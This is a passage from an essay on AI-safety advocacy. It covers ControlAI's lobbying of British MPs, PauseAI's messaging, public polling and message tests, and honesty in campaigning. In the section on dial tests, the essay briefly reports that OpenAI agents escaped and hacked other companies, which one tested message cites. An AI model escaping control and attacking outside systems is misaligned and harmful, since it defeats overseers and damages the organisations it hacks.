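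Readers made this objection in the comments on *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. One pointed out that only about 35 of the 112 supporters at the time were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The same reader looked up five of these MPs at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. A routine motion on the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 signatures that month, so it may not be hard to get a few dozen MPs to sign something critical of AI. Another argued that attention and information may be enough to get a signature, but that lawmakers won't pass a law that costs companies a lot of money unless they accept the worldview behind it.

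Alfour replied that his essay was not an impact report. He wanted to show that experts had been wrong to say that politicians could not be talked to about extinction, and the signatures support his view. He described his longer-term goal as a series of public political actions that become steadily harder and more important.

ControlAI is a few steps into that series. The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. In March a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza and the co-author wrote in May. The Big Ask, by contrast, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. We can't tell from the signatures how many lawmakers would have become concerned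 anyway as AI received more news coverage.

A further weakness is that ControlAI has mainly briefed lawmakers outside the government, while ministers control most British legislation. Ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. A large group of backbench supporters can pressure ministers but cannot negotiate a treaty.

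ControlAI also lets the public contact politicians through its website. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. The emails may also have helped indirectly, for instance by making lawmakers more willing to meet.

### PauseAI and expert opinion

PauseAI campaigns for a pause, and its *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to refer to experts because many listeners will dismiss a warning of human extinction as crazy. It advises them to show people the surveys of researchers and mention that the three most cited AI scientists have all warned about the risk. It also tells them to stress uncertainty and avoid saying that AI will take over or that it will reach a particular level by a certain year. PauseAI thinks a significant chance of disaster soon is enough to justify caution.

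MIRI and PauseAI are honest in different ways. MIRI states its own conclusion as plainly as it can, while PauseAI relies on other people's estimates and a rule for acting under uncertainty. A listener who puts the risk at 5% can accept PauseAI's argument without first becoming nearly certain of doom. PauseAI also wants volunteers to show emotion and inspire hope, for example by pointing out that countries have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons.

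There is some evidence that citing experts works. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. But supporting socially beneficial AI is not the same as supporting a pause, and AI researchers agree much less about catastrophe than climate scientists do about warming.

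Expert surveys also give only mixed support for PauseAI's policy. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median risk estimate was 10%, but only 34% of respondents preferred slower progress. A volunteer who cites the 10% as expert support for a pause should also mention the 34%.

### Reaching a few hundred people

In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank argued that advocates should concentrate on the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs determine how much governments will do. These include ministers, senior officials, their advisers and some people inside AI companies. A campaign aimed only at a president would miss the people who write, enforce and explain the rules, and one aimed at everyone might not reach them either.

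According to the think-tank head, most of them have not considered extinction because nobody has raised it with them. Only about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk, though about 7% raised something like loss of control.

A single meeting probably won't change this. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". The think-tank head concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from people who are independent of one another. Although repeating someone else's point adds little in research, hearing it from a second trusted person may be what persuades an official that it matters.

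These small shifts can also be reconciled with ControlAI's results. If signing takes little effort and carries little risk, a slight change of attitude could lead an undecided person to sign, but it would not be enough to make them oppose their party or resist lobbying.

The argument leads to a call for donors to move money from research to advocacy. One advocate counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates working on US AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count relied on job titles, and the advocate did not publish the list. Both this advocate and the think-tank head led organisations that would benefit from the shift. Research can also reveal that a policy would do harm, and it is better to learn this before presenting the policy to several hundred officials.

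Some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. In international policy circles, talking about human-level AI can seem impolite or even slightly discredit the speaker, because people see it as an American imperialist idea. An advocate who gets this response may need a different messenger, such as a scientist from the official's own country, more than a better argument.

### Asking for what can pass now

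Other advocates choose a target policy that governments might accept soon, such as funding for testing, disclosure rules or the audit law. They can describe the danger in terms their audience already accepts, such as fraud, cyberattacks and national security. The policy needs to do some good on those grounds alone, and its supporters then do not have to agree on a p(doom).

One grant-maker who takes the risk of extinction seriously has defended this approach. This person thinks most of the concrete progress came from dozens of people who worked for years away from public attention. That progress includes government AI safety institutes, the EU's code of practice, the companies' safety frameworks and restrictions on chip exports. Public argument may be necessary, but someone also has to draft regulations and teach officials how to test models.

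A critic replied that the same work may have done more harm than good, because export restrictions may have intensified the race with China and company frameworks may have delayed rules that did not depend on the companies. The critic also suspects that people who could not discuss extinction openly tied it to politically divisive short-term issues, which left the policies vulnerable when a new government took office. Both sides admit they are largely guessing about these effects.

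Polls suggest that modest requests have plenty of public support. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters. Between 59% and 78% supported oversight of AI, depending on the wording, with the lowest support for national security testing of the most capable models. An "off switch" for the most powerful systems had the support of 86%, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans.

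That is almost the same phrase that MIRI uses for its smaller request. But many respondents may have pictured a button that turns off one dangerous system, whereas MIRI means an international ability to halt dangerous development. Respondents only had to say whether they agreed, and fewer might have done so if the question had mentioned a downside. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters that did mention one. Respondents consistently preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead. This helps an advocate of the audit law answer the objection about China, but it doesn't show that voters would choose a candidate for this reason. In 2025, only about 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem.

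### What message tests have found

In tests on the public, messages about present harms tend to do better than messages about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that existential risk did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives.

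Extinction may still belong later in the message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recorded their reactions with dials. The most successful argument for safety rules worked with all four groups, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked other companies, and ended with catastrophes that might come later. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond this way, but they can show which parts of a message lose an audience.

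Both tests are more useful for the audit law than for the halt. A parent who worries about chatbots may support a child-safety law and consider the problem solved once it passes. An advocate of a halt needs people to keep accepting the third part of the Engagious argument after the first two have persuaded them, and dial reactions can't show whether they do.

Information about catastrophe can also increase concern by itself. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Only 21% said they were "much more concerned". All these changes are self-reported, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected.

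The people who come to hear an argument can also differ from the people a campaign needs to convince. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were in that answer and how much priority the risk deserved. People who attend such a talk may already be worried about AI, so changes in their views would be a poor guide to how a sceptical senator would react.

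Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, current harms or AI's benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about the other, but it does not show how ministers divide their time or funders their money.

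*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers that larger claim. Critics say, for example, that warnings of extinction created hype and investment and gave technology executives more influence over regulation. The paper argues that ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the increased fear more simply. It accepts that a message could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down present harms. PauseAI avoids this by telling volunteers to acknowledge present harms and explain that more powerful systems will make them worse.

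### How people hear a stated risk

Lina Khan presented her 15% p(doom) as optimism, apparently in comparison with people who give much higher figures. But a 15% chance of extinction means an expected 51 million deaths in the United States. Because the same number could support either a speech about optimism or a call for emergency laws, a campaign that persuades an official to say "15%" still has to persuade them to support a policy.

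A statement without a number can also be misunderstood. A listener could take "everyone dies" as a claim of complete certainty, or as an exaggerated way of saying that AI is rather dangerous. "A worryingly high chance" could sound like an urgent warning or like a polite way of saying that nothing will happen. MIRI accepts the risk of sounding extreme, while PauseAI accepts that its uncertainty may give people a reason to wait.

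The format also affects the numbers people give, as a side experiment with percentages and odds showed in the 2022 forecasting tournament. An advocate could make the public look frightened or calm by choosing the format, so a fair report of such a survey has to include how the question was asked.

An official choosing a policy needs the advocate's estimates of the risk with and without it. For the halt in the earlier example, an advocate could say, "I think there is a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 if development continues, and a 4% chance if the major powers stop it." This gives the date, the event and the difference that the policy would make. An official who expects secret projects, for example, can then dispute the 4% without accepting or rejecting the advocate's whole view of AI.

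### Honesty, credibility and motivated estimates

An effective message may mislead people. Before it focused on extinction, ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes (fake images, videos or voices of real people). One reader of Alfour's essay accused the campaign of using selective statistics to exaggerate the problem, and suspected its real purpose was to slow AI. Alfour answered that deepfakes make fraud easier and let people produce sexual images of others without consent. He said the simple public page led visitors to a report with fuller arguments, and asked the reader which claims were exaggerated.

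Both could be partly right. A warning about deepfakes can be true even if its author cares mostly about something else. One reasonable test is whether the advocate would still recommend the law to someone who accepted only the reason given in the message. If the law would do more harm than good judged on that reason alone, the advocate is using one danger to win support for a policy that only another could justify.

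The opposite complaint is that modest demands hide the real concern. Alfour thinks it is dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk to work on AI policy without making that belief very clear. PauseAI forbids "tactical self-censorship" because, if every organisation softened its message to protect its reputation, nobody would speak plainly. The head of the French think tank gives an example from an international consultation. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on AI, prepared a joint submission that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Its supporters saw it as a way to get a first hearing. The think tank refused to sign and sent its own submission.

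People who favour modest requests can reply that leaving something out of a first meeting is not a lie. An expert on audits who discusses audits has answered the question the official asked. The omission becomes deceptive if the official asks what worries the expert most and the expert still avoids the subject. It also has a practical drawback, because officials who adopt a rule without understanding the reason for it may have no reason to defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

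Advocates with extreme demands may lose the trust of officials who would have helped with smaller ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* broadens this criticism, suggesting that a violent attack, which some opponents of AI celebrated and safety groups condemned, may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition. Such a coalition could have given frightened or angry people a political outlet.

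There is limited evidence for the common reply that organisations can divide the work, with one asking for a halt and so making another's audit law look moderate. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, rather than a radical agenda. MIRI has a radical agenda but relies on books, interviews and briefings, so these experiments give little reason to expect that its demand for a halt will help the audit law. They don't show that it will hurt either.

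Polarisation is a further risk, since a treaty needs support that lasts through several elections. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) write that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They investigated why with a survey experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Consistent with their view, Democrats and Republicans support an off switch at similar rates. AI could become more polarising once party leaders take opposite sides on a bill. Advocates can reduce this risk by finding sponsors in both parties. PauseAI's rule against partisan politics and ControlAI's cross-party coalition are also meant to reduce it.

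Finally, people who have chosen a policy may adjust their estimate of the risk to support it. An organiser of the American campaign for a pause has accused others in AI safety of doing this. She would support a pause at a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe. She thinks some colleagues' political beliefs allow restrictions only against an extraordinary danger, so they come to believe that doom is almost certain. Another member of the AI safety community replied that people in it often say even a 1% or 10% risk justifies action. Neither gave enough examples to show how common the problem is.

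The organiser gave a more convincing example from her own experience. Her probability of the worst outcomes had risen from 20–40% in 2023 to about 60%. She attributed some of the increase to advances in AI and to political events, but most of it to feeling frightened and powerless every day. Opposing regulation or earning a living from AI could gradually lower someone's estimate in the same way.

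Working backwards makes this problem harder to avoid, because the advocate chooses the policy before deciding what to say about the danger. Advocates can guard against it by writing down, before the campaign starts, their estimates of the risk with and without the policy and what evidence would change those estimates. Someone who does not support the policy could then check any later revision. If an advocate's estimate rises from 10% to 40% in the month before a vote, the reviewer can ask what new evidence led to the change.
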